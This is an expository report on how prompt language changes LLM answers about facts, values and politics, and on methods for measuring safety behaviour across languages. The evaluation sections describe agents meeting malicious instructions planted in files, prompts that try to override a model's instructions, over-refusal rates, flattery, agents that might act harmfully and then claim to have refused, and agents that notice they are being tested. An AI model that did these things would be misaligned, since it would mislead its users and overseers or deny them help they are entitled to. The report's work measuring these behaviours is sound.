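GPT-5 was also right in another language but wrong in the source language 7.7 percent of the time (58.6 minus 50.9). This would be unexpected if it could reach the fact only through the source language. It suggests that chance affects any single answer, and Piratla and colleagues argue that chance explains most of the gap between languages.

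They distinguish two reasons a model may do worse on a translated question. It may prefer a different answer in the second language, or it may prefer the same answer less strongly. Suppose a model gives three candidate years scores of 3, 1 and 0 in Hindi, and the first year is correct. These scores convert to probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 percent. If the scores are half as large in Hebrew, the probabilities become 63, 23 and 14 percent. Accuracy on a single try falls by 21 points, but the model still ranks the years in the same order. If it answers ten times in Hebrew, its most common answer will usually be right.

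Piratla and colleagues therefore asked each question ten times per language. As they pooled more answers, the answers in the two languages became more similar. For about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions, the pooled answers became as similar as correct answers in different languages normally are. The remaining tenth of the questions could still contain all of GPT-5's gap, which is only 6 points, so this result doesn't show that noise explains 90 percent of the gap. Questions whose answer is a year give more direct evidence. On these, three of four models had no statistically significant gap in accuracy after ten answers were pooled, but such questions make up only 18 percent of the set, and the test could have missed a modest gap.

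Turning off the randomness in a model's answers does not replace asking repeatedly. When asked what year an Indian sports organization was founded, which was 1992, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered 1986 at the least random setting, but its answers averaged 1991.7 at the default setting.

Names seem to cause much of the drop in accuracy when a question is translated. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names in their source-language form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy.

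ECLeKTic probably overstates how much carries over between languages, since a fact missing from Hebrew Wikipedia may still appear on some other Hebrew page. Two groups avoided this problem by controlling the text given to the model. Lasik and colleagues invented 400 people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a home city. They trained small models to answer questions about all 400 in English and about half of them in a second language, then asked about the other half in that second language. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 46.75 percent correctly in French, the best result of any model, but 27.9 percent in Polish, 26.55 percent in Chinese and 14.9 percent in Japanese. Guessing would rarely succeed, as there were 20 cities and well over a hundred possible years. Polish names mostly stay the same in other languages, so unfamiliar names are less likely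 to explain the errors here. More pretraining on Polish text raised the Polish score to 42.4 percent.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed facts from the training data instead of adding them. They continued training a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. A model that could still complete a Persian sentence about where Einstein died had either learned the fact in English or guessed it. To make guessing harder, they chose four wrong options close to the right one, such as other cities in the same region. Most of the facts the model got right in English did not carry over to Persian, and facts about Persian figures, who are rare in English text, hardly carried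 over. Transfer looked much better when the wrong options were chosen at random, because a model that only links Persian names with Iranian cities can often rule out the wrong ones.

The evidence for language-specific stores of facts thus comes mainly from small models. The best large models of 2025 seem to have a mostly shared store but to retrieve facts from it less reliably in some languages than in others. However, the studies differ in how the models learned the facts as well as in model size. Lasik and colleagues taught their facts as short questions and answers, and a model may tie a fact learned that way more closely to its wording than one it has read in many articles.

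### Two documents that disagree

Language can also affect an answer when the model doesn't have to recall anything. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same topic, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. They then asked the same question in English or in the other language. The facts were newer than each model's training data, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong without the articles.

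In one condition, only the non-English article contained the fact. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points better when the question was in that article's language, while the larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well in both languages. In the other condition, the researchers changed the English article so that it contradicted the non-English one, for example by giving a different date. The models' answers then strongly tended to match the article in the language of the question. A Korean speaker and an English speaker could ask about the same event and get different dates from a model that had been given both articles, and they might not learn that the sources disagreed. Extra training reduced this preference by up to 61.5 percent.

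### Values and styles of judgment

The best-known study of values is *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, which Lu, Song and Zhang published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, they gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. The models rated statements about loyalty to a group, chose overlapping circles to represent relationships, and judged whether someone's personality or situation had caused their behavior. Both models' answers were more interdependent (putting the group first) and holistic (stressing context) in Chinese, and more independent and analytic in English. The language also affected GPT's practical advice when it was asked to choose an insurance slogan. It leaned toward "Your family's future" in Chinese and "Your future" in English.

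In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that the study used two models and only 4 to 12 items per task, and that Lu and colleagues did not release their items or prompts. They also object to testing a program with scales that assume the respondent has a self. Differences in training data or tokenization could produce the same pattern even if the models have nothing resembling a cultural outlook.

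They wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Prompt language had no overall effect in any of the four, but it affected GPT's answers in two experiments and ERNIE's in one. It also affected ERNIE's answers in a small additional test with the overlapping circles.

This is good evidence against a general effect, but it is not an exact replication, because the items were new and the models had to justify every answer, which may itself change the answer. In the experiment on explaining behavior, the models were told in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. If using Chinese normally shifts answers by suggesting that the user is Chinese, that instruction would remove much of the effect.

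*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested each combination of model origin and prompt language. GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and an image generator from each company completed eight tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs per combination. The table shows six of the measures, averaged over both companies' models. Effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and a value around 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

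| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Effect size | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a generated landscape | 10.71 | 8.91 | 0.49 | Same direction |
| Objects mentioned when describing a scene | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |
| Blaming the group for a worker's lateness | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Same direction |
| Pairing things by relationship instead of category | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No effect |
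| Wanting to feel excited | 4.12 | 4.52 | 0.93 | Same direction |
| Wanting to feel calm | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.92 | Reversed |

East Asian participants tend to value calm more than Americans do, and Americans value excitement more. The models rated both higher in English. ERNIE in English gave calm the maximum rating in every run, which looks more like a cheerful tone learned in assistant training than a cultural preference.

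Pairing shows almost no language effect on average because the two models shifted by large amounts in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. Based on the published averages, GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, which matches the human pattern. Averaging over models can therefore hide language effects, which is also a reason for caution about Sun and Wang's overall results. The pairing results come from 100 runs of one story about a late worker and might not generalize to other stories.

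The language of a prompt can change a model's answers on a given task, sometimes by a lot, but the direction of the change depends on the model and the task. The three studies therefore do not support the idea that a model takes on a coherent Chinese outlook in Chinese and an American one in English.

### Political questionnaires in two languages

In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire. The questionnaire produces an economic score, where higher means further right, and a social score, where higher means more authoritarian. Each model answered three times under each of six instructions, one neutral and five based on Argentine political traditions. The table gives the average Spanish score minus the average English score, with 95 percent intervals.

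| Model | Economic shift in Spanish | Social shift in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 (0.57 to 1.51) | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.11) |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 (−0.51 to −0.03) | −0.33 (−0.66 to −0.04) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.32 (−0.06 to 0.74) | −0.58 (−0.72 to −0.45) |
| Qwen | 0.59 (0.35 to 0.84) | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.64) |
| Mistral | 0.13 (−0.42 to 0.63) | −0.07 (−0.37 to 0.18) |

Every model's average stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side in both English and Spanish. The shifts between languages were still large enough to change how models compared with each other. For example, GPT-3.5 was to the left of GPT-4o in English but to its right in Spanish.

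Even official translations may not be equivalent, since a Spanish statement about "the market" could be easier to agree with than the English one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a change in the model. They take shifts in French as a sign that translation is not responsible, but the French version could have its own translation problems. The differing signs in the table are better evidence against a translation effect, because if the Spanish wording made right-wing answers more attractive, it should have moved GPT-4o to the right along with Qwen. Translation might still affect each model differently, so the study needs a comparison group of bilingual people who answer both versions.

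### State media in the training data

When a model's answers about contested political facts differ between languages, researchers can try to trace the difference to its source. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started with the training text. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for long passages that also appear in news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of them in. State media may make up a larger share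 of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

The causal evidence comes from a training experiment by Waight and colleagues. They took Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave each version the same kind of post-training in English and compared its answers to 144 Chinese prompts about China with those of the original model.

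All three sets made the answers more favorable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, it described China as a democracy, not an autocracy, while the original model and the one trained on ordinary web text described it as autocratic. The English post-training did not undo the change.

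The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, followed by Korean, matching how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed somewhat. This pattern is consistent with a partly shared store of political claims, since a fully shared store should have produced similar shifts in every language and fully separate stores should have produced no shifts outside Chinese. However, Llama 2's limited ability in some of these languages may also have reduced the effect.

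Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When another language model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. These percentages don't measure how much more favorable the answers to the Chinese prompts were.

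The test covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where press freedom was low, the models tended to describe the government more favorably in that language than in English. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the test on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers. All the newer models still described China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favorable in both languages, so a small gap between languages does not guarantee that a model's answers are balanced.

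### Three causes that look alike

A model that praises a government more in Chinese than in English may have learned different things from its training text in each language. It may have inferred from the Chinese prompt that the user lives in China and adjusted its answer accordingly. Or it may have learned the unfavorable facts but recall them less reliably in Chinese, and so give a vague, polite answer. An audit that compares answers in the two languages would find the same difference in all three cases.

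| Cause | Asking the same question many times | Stating the user's country in a fixed language | Putting the relevant facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different training text | Answers settle on a different view in each language | Little change | The gap shrinks if the facts settle the question |
| A guess about who is asking | Answers settle on a different view in each language | Answers move with the country | The gap remains |
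| Weaker recall | Answers scatter more in one language, often around the same most common answer | Little change | The gap mostly disappears |

Repeating a question can identify weak recall but cannot separate the other two causes. Separating them requires naming the user's country in the prompt. Suppose a researcher asks the model again to choose between the insurance slogans, adds a passing remark such as "I live in China" or "I live in the United States", and records how often the model recommends the family slogan. The numbers in this example are invented.

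| User's stated country | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| United States | 28% | 34% |
| China | 56% | 62% |

The answers in the two languages differ by 30 points when the prompt doesn't give the user's country, but by only 6 when it gives the same country in both. Changing the country within one language moves the answer by 28 points. Most of the 30-point gap would then come from the model's guess about the user's country. If the figures for users in the United States were instead 29 percent in one language and 58 percent in the other, and the figures for users in China were similar, that guess would explain very little of the gap.

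The remark should not tell the model to play a role, because a model can imitate a Chinese person on request even if it does not treat everyone who writes in Chinese as Chinese. Lu and colleagues shifted the models' English answers by telling them to take the role of a Chinese person, so their result is only suggestive for the same reason. If the language gap persists, the result is still somewhat ambiguous, because the model may still treat a user who writes in Chinese from Chicago as culturally Chinese. Adding Singapore as a third country would help, because English and Chinese are both in everyday use there.

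The published studies rarely include this control. The pattern in the commercial audits by Waight and colleagues, including the correlation with press freedom, would also appear if models tailored answers to please users based on where they seem to live. Their training experiment shows that state media can cause such a gap, and the text they found in CulturaX makes it likely that state media contributes to the gap in commercial models, though how much is unknown. In the test with conflicting Wikipedia articles, the facts were in the prompt, so weak recall is not a plausible cause. The models may have favored the Korean account to suit a Korean speaker, or they may copy more readily from text in the language of the question.

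*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the crossed design, but it tests images. The study had six image generators draw 960 neutral situations, such as a teacher and students talking, and varied the prompt language and the country of the scene independently. When the language changed from English to Chinese, the images still leaned the same way overall on all six value scales, for example toward equality over hierarchy. Changing the country from the United States to China had a larger effect, but it mostly changed how strongly the images leaned, not in which direction. The study separates language from cultural content, but it specified the country of the scene, not the user's, so it does not test whether the generators respond to a guess about who is asking.

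### When the reasoning is in another language

Diskind and colleagues varied the language of the written reasoning but always gave the instructions in the language of the question. The table shows accuracy on general facts, which Wikipedia covers in all the languages tested.

| Question language | Direct answer | Reasoning in the same language | Going through English | Going through a language the model chooses |
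|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 49.4% | 62.2% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 70.6% |

Direct answers in Japanese were right 27 points less often than direct answers in English. When the model could choose its reasoning language, the difference was less than 4 points. The model could therefore recall much of what it got wrong when answering directly in Japanese, which again points to weak recall rather than missing knowledge. However, in the top row, which covers English questions, the second and third columns both amount to reasoning in English, yet they differ by 6 points. Part of the differences in other rows may therefore come from how the instructions were worded.

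Models sometimes recall facts better through a language other than English. On ECLeKTic, whose facts are local to one language, going through English raised accuracy by 9 points, while asking the model to work out where the fact came from and then pick a language raised it by 15. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that almost all models did better on questions originally written in Chinese and Korean than on English translations of them. This was true even of Llama 3 models that mostly replied in English. For those models, the language of the question affected recall more than the language of the reply did.

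The choice of reasoning language can also make a model more consistent. After correcting for accuracy as described above, Diskind and colleagues found that agreement between languages rose by 4.3 points over direct answers when the model chose its reasoning language, and by 6 points when they combined answers from separate attempts in many languages.

The effect of the reasoning language on answers about values and politics is largely untested. If a model reasons in English about a question asked in Chinese about the Chinese government, it might draw on its English training data and give a more critical answer, or it might still tailor its answer to a user who appears to be Chinese. An audit could distinguish these possibilities by asking the same question in Chinese every time, stating the user's country, and requiring the model to reason in Chinese in half the runs and in English in the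 other half.

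## How to measure safety behavior across languages

A difference in safety behavior between languages, such as refusing to help with fraud in English but helping in Swahili, is usually a failure, because developers generally mean their rules on harmful requests to hold in every language. Other differences, such as recommending one insurance slogan in English and another in Chinese, may only be the model adapting to its user. Poor translations, garbled replies and grading errors can make safety behavior appear to differ between languages when it does not.

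Much of the published experience with such tests comes from an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI models. The institutes first ran a trial on one model, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They then tested two chat models in ten languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives a first account of this work, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later round with agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security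 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Choosing the behaviors

A model can behave well in one respect and badly in another, so a test should measure several behaviors separately.

| Behavior | What the researcher presents | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | A request that the developer's rules forbid | The reply gives real help with it |
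| Over-refusal | A harmless request on a sensitive subject | The model declines |
| Flattery | A question the model answers correctly, followed by the user's wrong opinion | The model gives up the right answer |
| Honesty | An instruction to assert something the model knows to be false | The model asserts it |
| Conduct as an agent | A task with tools such as email or a bank account | The agent carries out part or all of a harmful act, or refuses a harmless task |

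Tests of flattery and honesty need a baseline in each language, because models recall facts less reliably in some languages than in others. A false statement in Hebrew, for example, may come from ignorance rather than dishonesty. Researchers should first ask each question several times without any pressure, and keep only the questions the model reliably gets right in both languages being compared.

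Models sometimes change their answers even when the user doesn't disagree, so a test of flattery should measure that too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model abandons 12 percent of its right answers in English and 20 percent in Korean when the user disagrees. If it also changes 3 percent in English and 9 percent in Korean when the user merely asks it to repeat the answer, disagreement adds 9 points in English and 11 in Korean. Ordinary instability then accounts for 6 of the 8 points between the languages. The grader should also check whether the model's claim changed, because a polite reply in Korean may open with something that sounds like agreement even if the claim stays the same.

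Being willing to guess is different from lying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports tests of both behaviors. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert low-harm falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did. It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In a language where the model recalls facts less well, the same willingness to guess would produce more wrong answers even if the model were just as honest.

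### Why a low harmful-answer rate is not enough

A model that declined every request would have a harmful-answer rate of zero but be useless. If a test contains only harmful requests, it is easy to miss that a model also declines some harmless ones. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 6% |
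| Language A | 10% | 2% |
| Language B | 10% | 15% |

In language A, the model declines fewer harmful and fewer harmless requests than in English, so it is probably less cautious overall. In language B, it answers more harmful requests and declines more harmless ones, which suggests that it has trouble telling them apart. A developer could make the model more cautious in language A while adding few refusals of harmless requests, but doing so in language B would raise an over-refusal rate that is already 15 percent.

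Published results show the same tension. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian). The table combines the results for all seven languages and converts the published rates of harmless responses into rates of harmful responses. A system prompt is standing instructions placed before the conversation, such as the one Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

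| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 declined none of the harmless requests but answered the most harmful ones. Adding the claude.ai system prompt removed most of its harmful answers and introduced a few unnecessary refusals. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Fable 5 on both measures, so improving on one does not always mean doing worse on the other. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use but included practical details that the graders counted against them.

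Native speakers should write the harmless requests, because the words that might trigger a needless refusal differ between languages. An English speaker can "shoot" a photo, but the usual French phrase, *prendre une photo* ("take a photo"), contains nothing alarming. A test translated from English would miss harmless French phrases that sound dangerous.

### Garbled replies

A model that handles a language poorly can look safe because its replies are useless. In a Telugu example from Vij and colleagues, the model was asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. It described him as a film star, added something incomprehensible about a village in the United States, switched to English and ended with the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. A grader looking only for leaked personal information might pass this reply, although the model showed no sign of recognizing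 a privacy problem.

Such replies need a category of their own. Suppose a researcher sends 200 harmful requests in each of two languages, again with invented results.

| Reply | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Safe and coherent | 190 | 130 |
| Incoherent or off topic | 0 | 60 |

If the researcher counts incoherent replies as safe, the harmful-answer rate is 5 percent in both languages. Among coherent replies, it is 5 percent in English and 7.1 percent (10 of 140) in the second language. Even 7.1 percent may be too low, because nobody knows how the model would have handled the 60 requests that got incoherent replies if it had understood them. If it would have answered them all, the rate would be 35 percent. A more fluent successor could therefore have a rate anywhere from 5 to 35 percent. An honest report would give that range and state that 30 percent of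 the replies were incoherent.

During the exercise, the institutes introduced a "not applicable" label for cases like these. Comprehension controls also help, as they do in a rotation test. Asking a harmless question about the same subject shows whether the model can discuss it in that language.

### Writing the prompts and repeating them

Safety prompts need the same translation checks as other parallel prompts, but what counts as harmful can also depend on where the user is. The Canadian team in the ten-language exercise translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and then judged the replies from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts that were meant to be malicious no longer counted as malicious under Canadian law. A researcher can avoid this by naming the place in the prompt or by choosing acts that are illegal almost everywhere. Translation can also leave English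 names in a prompt, and Vij and colleagues warn that this turns it into a mixed-language prompt, which makes the test less effective.

The language of the system prompt is another variable to control. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models in five languages on knowledge, mathematics and moral judgment. Accuracy and consistency were marginally lower with an English system prompt than with one in the language of the question. These were not safety tests, but a researcher should still use one of these two options throughout and check the other on a smaller sample. Anyone auditing a product should use the product's own system prompt, given how much the claude.ai instructions changed the results for Fable 5.1.

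Repeating each prompt shows whether harmful answers occur occasionally or reliably follow certain requests. An average rate of 4 percent could mean that every request has a 4 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, so about a third of requests would get at least one over ten attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). It could also mean that 4 percent of requests get a harmful answer every time, in which case repetition would reveal no more such requests. The first pattern matters more when users can ask again. The institutes based their published results on one run per language, although they checked three runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough.

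The number of different prompts limits how small a difference a test can detect. If the true rates are 4 percent in English and 8 percent in another language, a comparison with 700 prompts in each language has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With 100 prompts in each, the margin is about 6.6 points, which is larger than the 4-point gap. Vij and colleagues used 699 prompts in the full set but only 100 for some kinds of harm, so their figures for a single kind of harm in a single language are rough.

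### Correcting a gap for grader error

People can rarely read every reply in a test of this size, so another language model usually grades the replies, and people check some of them. The grader misses some harmful replies and wrongly flags some safe ones, and it may make both errors more often in languages it handles less well.

Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share of all answers that it flags is

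q = s p + f (1 − p),

which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the grader flags 4 percent of answers as harmful in English and 12 percent in a second language (all numbers in this example are invented). In English, it flags 95 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of safe ones, so the true rate of harmful answers is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or about 3.2 percent. In the second language, it flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 5 percent of safe ones, so the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2 percent. Correcting for the grader's errors reduces the gap between the languages from 8 percentage points to about 5.

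| Per 1,000 answers | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 32 | 82 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 30 | 74 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 10 | 46 |
| Total flagged | 40 | 120 |

The grader wrongly flags only one safe answer in twenty, but there are so many safe answers that more than a third of the flags in the second language are false alarms.

Grader error can also hide a gap between languages. If the grader flagged 4 percent of answers in both languages but caught only 60 percent of the harmful ones in the second language, with false alarms at 1 percent, the true rate of harmful answers in the second language would be 5.1 percent instead of 3.2.

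The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the false-alarm rate in the second language were 7 percent instead of 5, the estimate would drop from 8.2 to 6.0 percent, and if the rate were 3 percent, the estimate would rise to 10.3 percent. The share of harmful answers caught is harder to estimate, because a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 25 harmful ones.

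A more efficient audit has native speakers grade all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. In the example, they would confirm 74 of the 120 flagged answers. If they then found 2 harmful answers among 200 of the 880 unflagged ones, the estimated total would be

74 + 880 × (2 / 200) ≈ 83,

or 8.3 percent, without any need to know s or f. Two cases in 200 is still a small count. The 95 percent interval for the unflagged answers runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, which puts the overall rate between roughly 7.5 and 10.5 percent. Grading more of the unflagged answers would narrow it.

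### What native speakers catch

In the ten-language exercise, human graders and the AI grader disagreed on 18.9 percent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Disagreement was above 5 percent in six languages and at least as high in French as in Korean. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula because they combine missed harm with false alarms. But Vij and colleagues report that the most common disagreement was over replies that gave a warning and then helped anyway, which the AI grader often accepted. The AI grader, but not the human grader, passed one such reply to a user who claimed to have a lock of a named man's hair and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a professional but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

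Refusals also take different forms in different languages. Vij and colleagues found that models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt "no" would seem impolite. In Cantonese, some replies suggested legal alternatives and others told the user not to carry out the act they had asked about. A grader that looks only for equivalents of "I can't help with that" would undercount refusals in all these languages.

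Native speakers also make mistakes, and those in one country may be stricter than those in another. At least two people should grade each sampled reply without seeing the AI grader's verdict. All the teams should also grade a common set of English replies, to reveal differences in strictness. The institutes took steps toward this in the agent exercise by keeping the AI verdicts apart from the main grading sheet and having teams from Australia, Japan and Korea check the English grades.

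Developers publish some information about graders. For example, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text by a written safety policy, has a section on multilingual performance. Such figures can help in choosing a grader, but an audit is still necessary because a grader's error rates depend on the replies it judges.

### Chat models since 2023

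In 2023, researchers found that chat models answered harmful requests considerably more often in low-resource languages than in English. In more recent results, the gap is smaller for some models and very large for others.

The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Native speakers judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, usually scored lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it.

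The pattern varied with the kind of harm. Replies were worst when a prompt tried to override the model's instructions. On those prompts, only about half of at least one model's replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on a single kind of harm, about twice the largest overall gap between languages.

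*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often smaller open models give harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail.

| Language | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Chinese | 1.2% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 20.3% |
| Korean | 5.0% | 14.6% | 19.2% | 52.4% |
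| Bengali | 6.7% | 20.3% | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Swahili | 5.2% | 14.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Both models did better in English than in any other language on both sets, but the order of the other languages depends on the set of requests. Llama gave harmful answers more often in Swahili than in Korean on AdvBench-x, but less often on MultiJail. Garbled Swahili replies that passed as safe could have contributed to this reversal, but so could differences in the requests' wording or subject.

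GPT-4o graded these replies, so the gaps include its errors in each language. Correcting for the invented error rates from the worked example would put Gemma's MultiJail rates at 1.6 percent in English and 18.0 percent in Bengali, and would shrink the gap only from 17.8 points to 16.4. Grader error could explain the whole gap only if GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 19 percent of the safe Bengali answers, which seems unlikely, particularly since AI graders in the institutes' exercises tended to be too lenient.

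The public figures for the newest commercial models give less detail about individual languages. Fable 5.1's harmful-answer rate of 5.33 percent without a system prompt is an average over seven languages. The rate could be about the same in all of them, or 4 percent in six and 13 percent in the seventh. On claude.ai, the average is only 0.47 percent. If every language had the same number of requests and all the harmful answers came from one language, the rate in that language would still be only about 3.3 percent. A large gap among these languages is therefore unlikely on claude.ai, at least for single requests like those in the test. But all seven are major languages with plenty of written text, so the result doesn't extend to Telugu or Swahili.

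The figures may not hold for the next version either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to 5.1 in November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. An overall improvement like this could narrow or widen the gap between languages, depending on which languages it occurred in.

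### Agents in nine languages

Agents did much worse than chat models in the institutes' tests, although the models, tasks and scoring differed. Seah and colleagues gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, replacing Cantonese and Malay with Hindi. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which the agent came across a malicious instruction in a file or web page, or had to notice a risk that the user had overlooked, such as a password in a draft post.

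The larger, closed agent passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46 percent. The smaller, open one passed between 14 and 35 percent, averaging 23. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger agent. With 156 tasks per language, the gap between two languages for one agent has a margin of error of about 11 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

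The pass rate also mixes safety with technical failures. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused, which is a sensible way to count over-refusal, but on some harmless tasks it also failed if it could not operate the tools. Such breakdowns affected about 30 percent of harmless tasks in English. Translation made this worse, because a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The agent's score in that language would then fall for reasons unrelated to its conduct. A clearer report would give separate rates for harmful acts, needless refusals and technical failures in each language.

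Grading these runs was less reliable than grading chat. One AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of the runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both graders were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin. Correcting every language with the error rates found in English would therefore push some estimates in the wrong direction.

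Part of the problem was avoidable. The instructions asked the AI graders to decide whether each task was malicious before judging the agent's conduct, and the graders wrongly classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The French team pointed out that the researchers already knew which tasks were malicious, and wrote a version of the instructions that asked only about the agent's conduct.

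Some agents also remarked that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such runs for one agent and five for the other in English, but did not count them in the other languages. If a model recognizes a test more often in one language and behaves differently because of it, the test will show a gap between languages that users would not encounter.

### Flattery, honesty and long conversations

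Most of these results concern requests for harmful help. Neither joint exercise tested flattery, and honesty was tested only indirectly, when people checked whether an agent's reasoning, actions and final message were consistent. An agent that carried out a harmful task and then said it had refused would fail this check. At least 84 percent of runs passed in every language. A failed run may reflect confusion rather than deceit.

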